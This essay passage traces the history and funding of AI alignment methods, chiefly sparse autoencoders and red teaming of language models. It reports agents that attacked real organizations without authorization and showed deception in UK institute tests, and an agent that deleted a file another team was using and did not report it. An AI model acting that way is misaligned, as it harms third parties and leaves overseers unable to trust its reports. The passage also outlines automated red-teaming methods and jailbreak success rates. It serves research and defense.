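Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to the inference, arguing that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into meaningful features might not beat a linear probe at classification. On this view, the experiment tested whether simple combinations of concepts generalize better, and the result should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole. Marks thought such tools were mainly valuable for overseeing a model when nobody has labeled examples of the unwanted behavior.

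Marks gave an example from earlier research, in which people removed the influence of gender from a program that guessed professions from biographies. They inspected the program's features and switched off the irrelevant ones, without using any data that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive.

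The probing test was a reasonable way for Google DeepMind to decide what its researchers should work on, though Marks was right that it can't show whether the features are real. If a method can't beat an alternative that needs less compute on tasks people care about, its supporters need to name tasks where it can. Marks also conceded that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

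Broader tests reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes built on sparse features didn't consistently beat simpler probes, even in difficult conditions such as mislabeled data. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in datasets, one of the uses of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had praised. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, but their promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative for comparison. Two members of Google DeepMind's team were co-authors, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

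*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common quality scores for sparse autoencoders were broadly similar whether the transformer was trained or had random weights. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data with known features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Such figures depend heavily on the setup. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another artificial test, in which one type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. This is a serious difficulty in practice because nobody knows the right number of features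 to use at a time for a real language model.

### Who continued

Anthropic continued the research. Its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, came out within days of Google DeepMind's announcement. Although Google DeepMind had given the research lower priority, in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of tools that other people could use to do this research on its Gemma 3 models.

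Some researchers defended a narrower use. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends using the method to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the concept and label examples first. Smith and colleagues also considered discovery the most promising use, though they weren't sure it should be the field's main focus.

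Universities have also continued to study sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg reviewed 138 studies, some published the month before. They recommend starting with a linear probe when the target is known, and using sparse autoencoders when a reusable set of features would help with discovery or with many different questions. In one benchmark they describe, researchers tried to make a language model answer in a chosen language. Changing the model's activity directly scored 84.5 and changing sparse features scored 42.3, although the two methods acted on different layers.

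Other researchers have returned to studying single neurons. The survey cites a 2026 paper by Aryaman Arora and co-authors, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. If the title's claim holds widely, researchers may be able to trace many circuits without training an autoencoder.

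## Red teaming

Red teamers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Unlike interpretability researchers, they can work without examining the model's internals.

The term "red teaming" comes from the Cold War, and the US Air Force paid for some of the first organized red-team attacks on computers. Two papers from 2022, one from DeepMind and one from Anthropic, did much to establish red teaming for language models. They drew mainly on research into inputs that fool machine learning systems, and their related work sections do not cover the military history.

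### War games and missile submarines

In the mid-1950s two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military, designed rival versions of a "Cold War Game". One version relied on game theory and failed because its designers couldn't turn human behavior into usable numbers. The other, designed by RAND's social scientists, spread to universities and the State Department, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021).

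According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by the 1960s the US military was calling the side that played the Soviet Union the red team and its own side the blue team. The practice is older than the name, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to Prussian war games of the early 19th century.

One of the Pentagon's longest-running red teams belongs to the Navy, which set it up in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) called the team a success but judged the Pentagon's overall record "mixed at best". The Navy's team had steady funding and access to the details of the submarines, and it reported to a senior official outside the submarine program who could order changes. Other red teams failed because the bureaucracy they were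 supposed to challenge absorbed them, or because they were too far from the decisions for anyone to use their findings.

### Tiger teams

Computer security became a military problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once and one user might be able to read another's secrets. RAND tested the defenses of some early systems for the government. In 1972 Roger Schell, an Air Force major, commissioned a study from a panel under the consultant James Anderson. The panel reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division funded the study, according to the title page of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972).

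*Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) described several of these break-ins. One team got every user's password on an IBM machine simply by having it print the password file. Another target was Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell that had better security than its competitors. The Air Force offered to pay for improvements, but Honeywell at first declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the Air Force then attacked the system to show that it wasn't.

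The team broke in and hid a back door in Honeywell's master copy, which Honeywell then sent to its customers. Honeywell couldn't find the back door even after learning it existed. The company later built a new version that corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke into that one too, through a flaw the corrections had introduced.

### Inputs that fool a classifier

The other line of research began with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a machine learning system get them wrong. Two groups published influential papers on them in 2013.

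Battista Biggio and co-authors, mostly at the University of Cagliari in Italy, fooled programs that recognized handwritten digits or detected malicious PDF files. They were security researchers who wanted to know how well a trained detector would resist someone trying to evade it. The regional government of Sardinia funded the work, and Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation supported one author.

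Christian Szegedy and his co-authors were trying to understand neural networks, and their paper also compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and networks that had classified the originals correctly misclassified the altered versions. They worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and the paper names no grant. Two of them, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had written early papers on visualizing neurons.

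Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford brought the idea to reading tests in 2017. They gave each passage an extra sentence that resembled the question but didn't affect the answer. The average score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%, which suggests that they were matching words more than understanding the text. A National Science Foundation fellowship, Facebook and Microsoft paid for the research.

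By 2021 Facebook researchers were paying people to provoke chatbots into saying offensive things. They collected about 5,000 conversations in a dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which both 2022 papers used or built on.

### A language model writes the questions

People are expensive and tend to think of the same questions. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, therefore had a model write them. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. The test had three steps:

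1. Gopher itself served as the red team. The researchers gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list.
2. The chatbot answered each question.
3. A classifier, which was a smaller model trained on Facebook's conversations, estimated the probability that the answer was offensive.

The first 500,000 questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, or 3.7%. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves, so ordinary users might well have asked them.

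The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the questions more effective. If the classifier gave an answer a probability p of being offensive, the reward for the question was −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had favored questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because the chatbot answered them badly. A developer needs more varied questions to learn how a chatbot fails in general.

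The same setup found other problems. The chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words of its training text in 1,709 answers. When the questions asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. Some failures had an obvious remedy. For example, one offensive joke occurred 546 times in the training text, and developers could remove it before training the next model.

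Of the 100 most common phrases in successful machine-written questions, 35 never appeared in what people had written for the Facebook dataset. This is fairly good evidence that the two approaches find different failures, although the model also wrote far more questions. The main weakness is the classifier, because the test will miss any kind of harm the classifier doesn't detect, however many questions the model writes.

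"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" had nine authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind. One of them, Ethan Perez, was also at New York University and thanked the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for fellowships.

### 324 people and four kinds of model

Anthropic collected its attacks from people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they were talking to.

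| Model | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a preference model scored as least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, often because it was evasive |
| RLHF | Trained to score well with the same preference model | Harder to attack as size increased, according to the preference model |

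The result for RLHF is weaker than it looks, because harm was measured with the same preference model that the RLHF models were trained to score well on. That training partly explains their good scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

People disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, and a few reused a template to earn money faster. None of the workers tested whether the models would write harmful code, although the models had learned some programming.

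Most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, all the attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000. A large university grant could have covered that, but a university would have had more trouble getting access to a 52-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic also trained the preference model on the workers' choices between replies, and it reused requests from this project as training data for its constitutional AI paper later that year. Anthropic released the dataset, which is unusual because, as Ganguli and colleagues noted, companies have strong reasons to keep embarrassing findings private.

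### What AI took from the military

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed bringing red teaming from the military and cybersecurity to AI, with DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest, as one model. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both that report and Anthropic's 2022 study, so someone at Anthropic knew about the older tradition.

AI red teaming kept computer security's practice of having an organization appoint people to attack its own system, but the procedures were different. A tiger team consisted of a few specialists who studied one machine until they could demonstrate a break-in. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no known expertise and produced thousands of short examples for statistics and training. Ganguli and colleagues called their work "heavily inspired" by adversarial testing of language systems, and they consulted professionals who deal with harmful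 content online about how to protect workers. Perez and colleagues related their method to Szegedy's adversarial examples and listed Jia and Liang among those who had built test questions by hand.

Practitioners still describe the job in two ways. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outside red-teaming firms talked about simulating attackers to find technical risks, while another participant compared the work to content moderation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that, besides security testing, the term increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers.

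AI red teaming took its name and general idea from the military tradition, and most of its early methods from machine learning. The two traditions were never fully separate, though. Biggio's group came from computer security, and the "build, break, fix" approach that Ganguli and colleagues cite shares its name with a University of Maryland contest in secure programming. Now that models act as agents that can use computers, testing them also looks more like the work of a tiger team.

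### Government programs and a hacker conference

DARPA announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception in 2019, six years after the papers by Biggio and Szegedy. It expanded existing research by paying universities and companies to develop defenses against adversarial examples and tools for testing them. A later DARPA program, SABER, set out to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems, which is very similar to what Schell's tiger teams did.

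In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to break eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Nonprofit groups organized the event, the White House's science office backed it, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta supplied the models. Participants had 50 minutes each and produced more than 17,000 conversations. The event was closer to Anthropic's crowdworker study than to a tiger team, because 50 minutes is too short to study a system in depth.

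Two months later President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the government. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models. In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies had given them early access to both models.

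Testing agents carries its own risks. The 2018 report defined red teaming as an attack with limits that prevent lasting damage, and human attackers can agree to such limits. Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" in UK institute tests. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker described the agents' online actions as unauthorized.

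The White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced models that August but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping the framework secret may stop developers from preparing for the tests, but it also means outsiders can't judge what passing them shows.

### Attacks as a business

University researchers, some of them at Carnegie Mellon, have published automated methods for finding attacks on language models. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public contests to break them. In October 2026 it relaunched its contest platform for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

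In December Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's public contests supply attacks for the tests. In a benchmark where attackers seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once about 76% of the time if attempts succeeded independently.

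Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reported rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This kind of cheating can happen without an attacker, so the benchmark goes well beyond the older meaning of red teaming.

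Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but other researchers can't repeat the tests exactly.

### What a failed attack proves

Schell gave the main criticism of red teaming in 1979, in a passage on the "futility of evaluation by penetration". Testing every program that might break into a large computer would take longer than the sun will last. New attackers kept finding holes after earlier teams had found all they could, and repairs created more. The defender has to find every hole because an attacker needs only one. Schell thought the greatest danger would come later, when computers were secure enough for a tiger team to fail to break in and people took the failure as proof of safety.

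The criticism applies at least as strongly to language models, which accept almost any text. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks did not include a type that its staff already knew about.

The security researcher Matt Bishop accepts that testing can never show that a system has no flaws, but argues that a failed attack still provides information. Testers can say that the specific flaws they looked for aren't there, which gives some idea of how well the designers did their work. Perez and colleagues make a similar argument about probabilities. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. In their test, the model gave only one address in response to 100,000 questions about home addresses, and that one was apparently invented. They concluded that the risk of revealing real addresses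 was low.

This reply works for ordinary users, whose questions may resemble the test questions, but not for a determined attacker, who will look for questions that don't. As a partial remedy, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests that testers state which system they are attacking, what kind of attacker they have in mind, which weakness they are looking for and what would count as success. Readers can then see what a clean result covers.

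Schell's alternative was a security kernel, a small core of software that controls all access to information and that mathematicians can prove correct. Proving it correct wouldn't require imagining every attack. The Air Force ordered this work stopped in 1976, when $8 million of it was complete and about $10 million remained.

Nobody has found an equivalent inside a language model, where behavior depends on billions of weights and no small part controls the rest. But developers can apply the idea outside the model by using conventional software to restrict which files and networks an agent can reach. The agents in the UK tests could attack real organizations only because they were connected to them.

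## What the seven cases share and where they differ

For most of the seven methods, different organizations stated the idea, made it work and applied it at scale.

| Method | Who first stated the idea, and who paid | Who first made it work | Who scaled it | Who works on it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Universities in Texas, France, Germany and Oregon, 2009–2012; mostly public money | The same groups, on small tasks | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017; OpenAI for language models, 2019–2022 | AI companies, the Allen Institute for AI |
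| DPO | Stanford, 2023; Stanford programs and the US Navy | Stanford, with data from OpenAI and Anthropic | The Allen Institute and others, from 2024 | Open projects such as Olmo |
| Constitutional AI | Rewriting stage: NYU (Open Philanthropy, NSF and others), OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022. AI feedback stage: Anthropic, with investors' money | Anthropic, 2022 | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI (related methods), the Swiss AI Initiative |
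| Debate | OpenAI, 2018, when donors funded it | NYU, 2023, with human debaters | Nobody yet | UK AI Security Institute, CSIRO, universities |
| Interpretability | University of Montreal, 2009; no funder named | Montreal, then Oxford and NYU, 2013 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic, university groups |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cornell, 1996 (sparse coding); US National Institute of Mental Health | On language models, Huben and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, university groups |
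| Red teaming | RAND and the US military, 1950s–1970s; public money | Air Force tiger teams; for chatbots, Facebook, 2021 | DeepMind and Anthropic, 2022 | AI companies, government institutes, Gray Swan, universities |

Some of these entries depend on where the history starts. For example, if the 1981 theory of alternating computation counts as the first statement of debate, then debate originated 37 years earlier, mostly at IBM.

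### Public money for ideas, companies for scale

In a common account of AI research, governments pay universities for early ideas and companies later make them work at scale. RLHF and sparse autoencoders fit this account best. Red teaming fits loosely, because the Air Force carried out many of the early attacks itself, and some of the later research on fooling neural networks came from Google and Facebook. Interpretability probably fits, since the 2009 paper came from the University of Montreal, which is public, but the paper lists no funder.

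DPO went in the other direction, from a company to a university. OpenAI's researchers had defined the training objective, and a university group found a way to achieve it with less computation. The debate technique started at OpenAI, and governments took it up only years later.

Constitutional AI is the hardest case for this explanation. Its AI feedback stage began at an investor-funded company, and its rewriting stage came only partly from publicly funded research. Constitutional AI does still train a reward model on comparisons, an approach that universities developed largely with public money. But if origins that distant count, no company invention could be a counterexample. Public money also paid for much of the early work on reinforcement learning, for example, so every company method that uses it would be credited to the government.

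The Pentagon had a similar problem in the 1960s, when it tried to find out whether its research spending had paid off. In *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists traced what was new in 20 weapons and other military systems to 710 research events. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, but they counted only work done after the Second World War, which excluded the basic physics that the engineers relied on. A rival study for the National Science Foundation, known as TRACES, examined civilian inventions, went back more than 30 years in some cases, and classed about 70% of the events as research without a practical mission. Each study found that the kind of research its sponsor funded had contributed most.

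The Pentagon's study also found that basic research aimed at a specific problem typically took nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The alignment cases look similar. Oregon State's work on comparing short clips, which was always about teaching machines, reached OpenAI and DeepMind in five years. The model of the visual cortex took 25 years to reach a transformer.

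### Did concern about AI risk decide which ideas survived?

On this view, the old ideas were available to everyone, and people who feared advanced AI picked the useful ones. RLHF is good evidence for it. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training systems on expensive human judgments was impractical. He worked on it anyway, partly because more ambitious methods such as debate would need the same machinery. People tend to remember their own motives generously, but the 2017 paper does open with the danger of misaligned AI.

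Debate, Constitutional AI and the push after 2022 to use sparse autoencoders on language models also came from people with this concern. The inventors of debate seem to have arrived at the idea through their own work, so "revived" is too strong a word in that case.

The explanation doesn't fit DPO, which came from a group whose funders had other purposes. It also doesn't fit the Heidelberg translation research or the first use of sparse coding on a transformer, neither of which grew out of concern about AI risk. It partly fits red teaming. Facebook wanted chatbots that didn't offend people, while some of Anthropic's red teamers had been writing about the dangers of AI since 2018.

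Concern about risk therefore better explains who put serious effort into a method before it was obviously profitable than who thought of it.

### Would someone have found these methods anyway?

Several groups reached similar results at nearly the same time, which suggests that the results were not hard to reach by then. Two groups working on translation trained systems on simulated ratings within about two months of the 2017 paper on human comparisons. Two groups published work on learned rewards for language tasks in September 2019, and two published work on sparse autoencoders for language models three weeks apart in 2023. The translation research is the best evidence because it came from a different field with a different problem. The sparse autoencoder work is weaker evidence because the researchers had been in contact.

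Christiano has also said that RLHF would have happened eventually, and that doing it early mainly gave researchers more time to work on what came next. A critic replied that when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the only leading companies with their own RLHF systems were OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of the same people had worked at both. This overlooks DeepMind's Sparrow. But Sparrow was not fully independent of OpenAI, because Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback for language models, co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

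Even an inevitable discovery can come very late. OpenAI used DPO's central formula in 2019, but nobody published the rest of the algebra until 2023. The argument for inevitability is most convincing for methods that improve a product, such as RLHF, DPO and red teaming, because companies would eventually have looked for them. It is much weaker for debate, which still has no commercial use. OpenAI's debate paper came 21 years after Feige and Kilian described two competing provers.

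### People who changed employers

Olah took circuit analysis with him from company to company, Irving took debate into government, and Perez contributed to three of the methods at three different organizations. In these cases, a few people's job histories are a better predictor of where the next paper appeared than a list of funders.

RLHF at OpenAI is a counterexample. Irving built up the team that applied it to language models, then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over until he left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike succeeded him. InstructGPT came out in 2022. By then OpenAI had models, labelers and customers that a departing researcher couldn't take along. Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders doesn't fit either, because the team changed direction with largely the same members. DPO didn't require anyone to move, because everything needed to develop it was available in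 published papers and data.

Institutions therefore matter most when a method depends on something only they have, and the movement of people matters most when the important knowledge is hard to write down, such as which experiments are worth trying or how to tell when training has gone wrong.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety without meaning to. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* compares their work with that of people connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Leech counted the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind in the second group, along with nonprofits, independent researchers and several university centers. He was therefore comparing people who were trying to make AI safe with people who weren't,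 more than universities with companies.

Leech started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied it by the share of their work that might be relevant:

$$\text{relevant share} = C \times CS \times SL + S \times SL$$

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of the capability work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with controlling far more advanced systems. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, assuming that adjacent work is worth a fifth as much as work aimed at the problem. The model left out industry, other academic fields, and the mentors and political influence that universities provide.

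As a made-up example, suppose C is 80%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are each 10%. The relevant share is then 1.3%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 1,170 researchers, or 234 after the discount. Leech's counts of people working directly on safety included 37 full-time contributors to a specialist forum and about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. If there were 100 direct researchers, the academics would contribute more than twice as much as they did.

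Leech's own, more cautious conclusion was that the academic contribution was "at least on the same order" as the direct work, so it could be somewhat smaller. Leech was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had low confidence in the numbers.

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Shlegeris thought that the core problems need people who focus on them, and that the direct researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work. In the example above, this would make the academic contribution worth about 43 researchers instead of 234, which implies a discount of about 96%. Another commenter was unsure whether not knowing about the risk would make someone's research 10% or 98% less useful. Leech's result depends on this discount, which nobody has measured.

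Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, including TAMER and inverse reinforcement learning. Shlegeris named two from the direct researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and later judged that the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

The seven cases partly support each side. Sparse coding did nothing for alignment until people working on alignment took it up, as Shlegeris would expect. DPO helped almost immediately, even though none of its funding was for alignment. For RLHF, there may be no fair way to divide the credit, because it needed both an academic method and a company's effort to scale it.

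### The costs of working apart from universities

Many safety researchers now work in companies and nonprofits, publish online and train newcomers through their own programs. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025, Celia Ford argued that they gained speed this way but lost outside scrutiny and some of the public trust that universities have. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so her criticism comes from fairly close to the community.

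Ford's article also gives two reasons for the separation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

One drawback is that researchers repeat work they haven't read. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Another drawback is that a small group of friends, colleagues and funders can settle on the same few ideas and mistake their agreement for evidence.

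Debate is the best example of both insularity and outside correction. Its inventors didn't cite its closest precursor, and university researchers later corrected one of its main theorems. But the alignment community can also criticize its own methods, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety researchers are from ethics researchers, but not how separate they are from universities. In their map of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, so a small number of people account for much of the collaboration between the camps. They left out online preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work, so the map may miss some of the most isolated groups.

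This doesn't mean safety research should move back to universities. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an online debate, one participant suggested that the safety community should define problems and leave academics to solve them. Another objected that companies had made most of the progress in working out how networks compute their answers, even though the problem was well defined. In reply, someone mentioned SHAP and LIME, two academic tools for explaining a model's individual predictions.

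The history of interpretability supports the objection for circuits but not for visualization, linear probes or activation patching, which all came from universities. Of the seven methods, only DPO clearly follows the proposed division of labor. In most of the others, universities had the early idea and companies developed it, which is nearly the opposite.

### What tracing backward from successes leaves out

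These comparisons cover only methods that people still use or discuss. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admitted to the same limitation, writing that "only successes were studied", so its findings couldn't show which conditions would ensure success.

Suppose governments paid for 200 projects, of which four produced useful methods, while companies ran 20, of which three did. The success rate would be 2% for governments and 15% for companies, but counting only the seven successes would make governments look slightly better. The real numbers are unknown, and governments could just as easily have the higher success rate.

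The choice of successes also affects the findings. The Pentagon's study found that 95% of the research used in its weapons had Defense Department support, although the department had paid for only about 60% of relevant American research. The department may have funded the right things, or weapons designers may mostly use research that their own customer paid for. Similarly, methods often become well known because AI companies adopt them, so a list of well-known methods will tend to contain methods that companies scaled. Debate is an exception, because it became well known without any company using it at scale.

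Failed government projects leave some records. The Air Force's unfinished security kernel is still part of the history of red teaming because Schell published an account of it. A company can drop a project without telling anyone. In 2017 Christiano and a colleague at OpenAI tried human feedback on an older kind of language model, found the results unpromising and didn't scale the project up. Outsiders know about this because Christiano mentioned it years later. Projects that researchers never start leave even less evidence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that researchers avoided some projects because they expected trouble getting approval.

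Nonprofit projects can disappear this way too. Leech originally reported that about half the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment nonprofits, was on a machine learning agenda it had announced in 2016. Commenters on the post, including a member of the institute's staff, explained that it had done little of this work. Leech was surveying the field carefully and still mistook a stalled project for a major one, so a historian working from citations years later would probably miss the project altogether.

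A fairer test would start with a list made before the results were known, such as the 37 teams the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015, and track what became of every team. Outsiders could do the same for a company's research only if the company published a list of the projects it had started.

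## Who pays for alignment research now

The papers behind most of these methods acknowledge funding from organizations that weren't trying to align AI, such as the US Navy and the National Institute of Mental Health. Today several funders deliberately support alignment research, and the largest expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Nobody knows the total, partly because AI companies employ many of the researchers and disclose very little about what they spend on this staff.

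Published figures also differ in whether they count money promised, committed or spent. A donor may promise money years before giving it, and a grantmaker may commit to a grant that the recipient spends over several more years. Most figures for philanthropy count commitments.

### Foundations and private donors

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring new people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, $352 million in August 2026 alone.

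Part of the increase comes from large multiyear grants. Irving's new research group, Resolution, received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The Redwood and Epoch grants add $138 million to Coefficient's commitments when they are approved, but they fund only about $58 million of work a year. Spending on research will therefore rise more slowly than commitments.

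Coefficient Giving says it is making grants quickly partly because AI might transform the world within a few years. It also expects new donors and wants organizations to be ready to use their money. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, got an initial $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Decisions this fast leave less time to catch a bad idea, which matters more when one funder provides most of the money.

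The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, covers the other large donors. Many of its numbers are best guesses. The table uses Coefficient's own figures, which differ from the bulletin's estimate of $400 million for 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own projection of commitments |
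| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Guess from its plans for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Plan stated in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Announced plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Guess |

Including a few smaller funds, the 2025 figures add up to about $500 million, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient. The true total may be a little lower because some funders give to one another, so the same money can be counted twice.

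The projections for 2026 are much less reliable. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, listed a running total of $89 million on its website at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June. The bulletin doubled the $177 million difference to estimate the full year. If one unusually large gift arrived in the spring, that method would count it twice.

The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is weaker still. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the bulletin guessed that a quarter would go to AI safety. The foundation lists "AI Resilience" as one of its three initial priorities, but that program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so alignment will probably get much less than $250 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also supports animal welfare, so its $100 million may not all be for AI.

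Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academics, comes closest to the older pattern of paying professors to do research. Its 2025 program on the science of AI safety made 27 grants averaging about $370,000, roughly a fifth of the $1.8 million average that the bulletin's figures imply for Coefficient.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded 37 research teams in 2015, isn't in the bulletin. It received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million in 2021 and pays for fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. But it also does a lot of policy work, so it spends much less on alignment than its overall budget.

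### Government budgets

Governments spend less than the largest foundation does on programs whose stated purpose is alignment. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million and has since described its funding as £66 million a year. That money also pays for testing models and for research on misuse, so only part of it supports alignment.

The institute's Alignment Project makes grants specifically for alignment research. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute had already joined as partners. The fund is worth roughly $36 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026.

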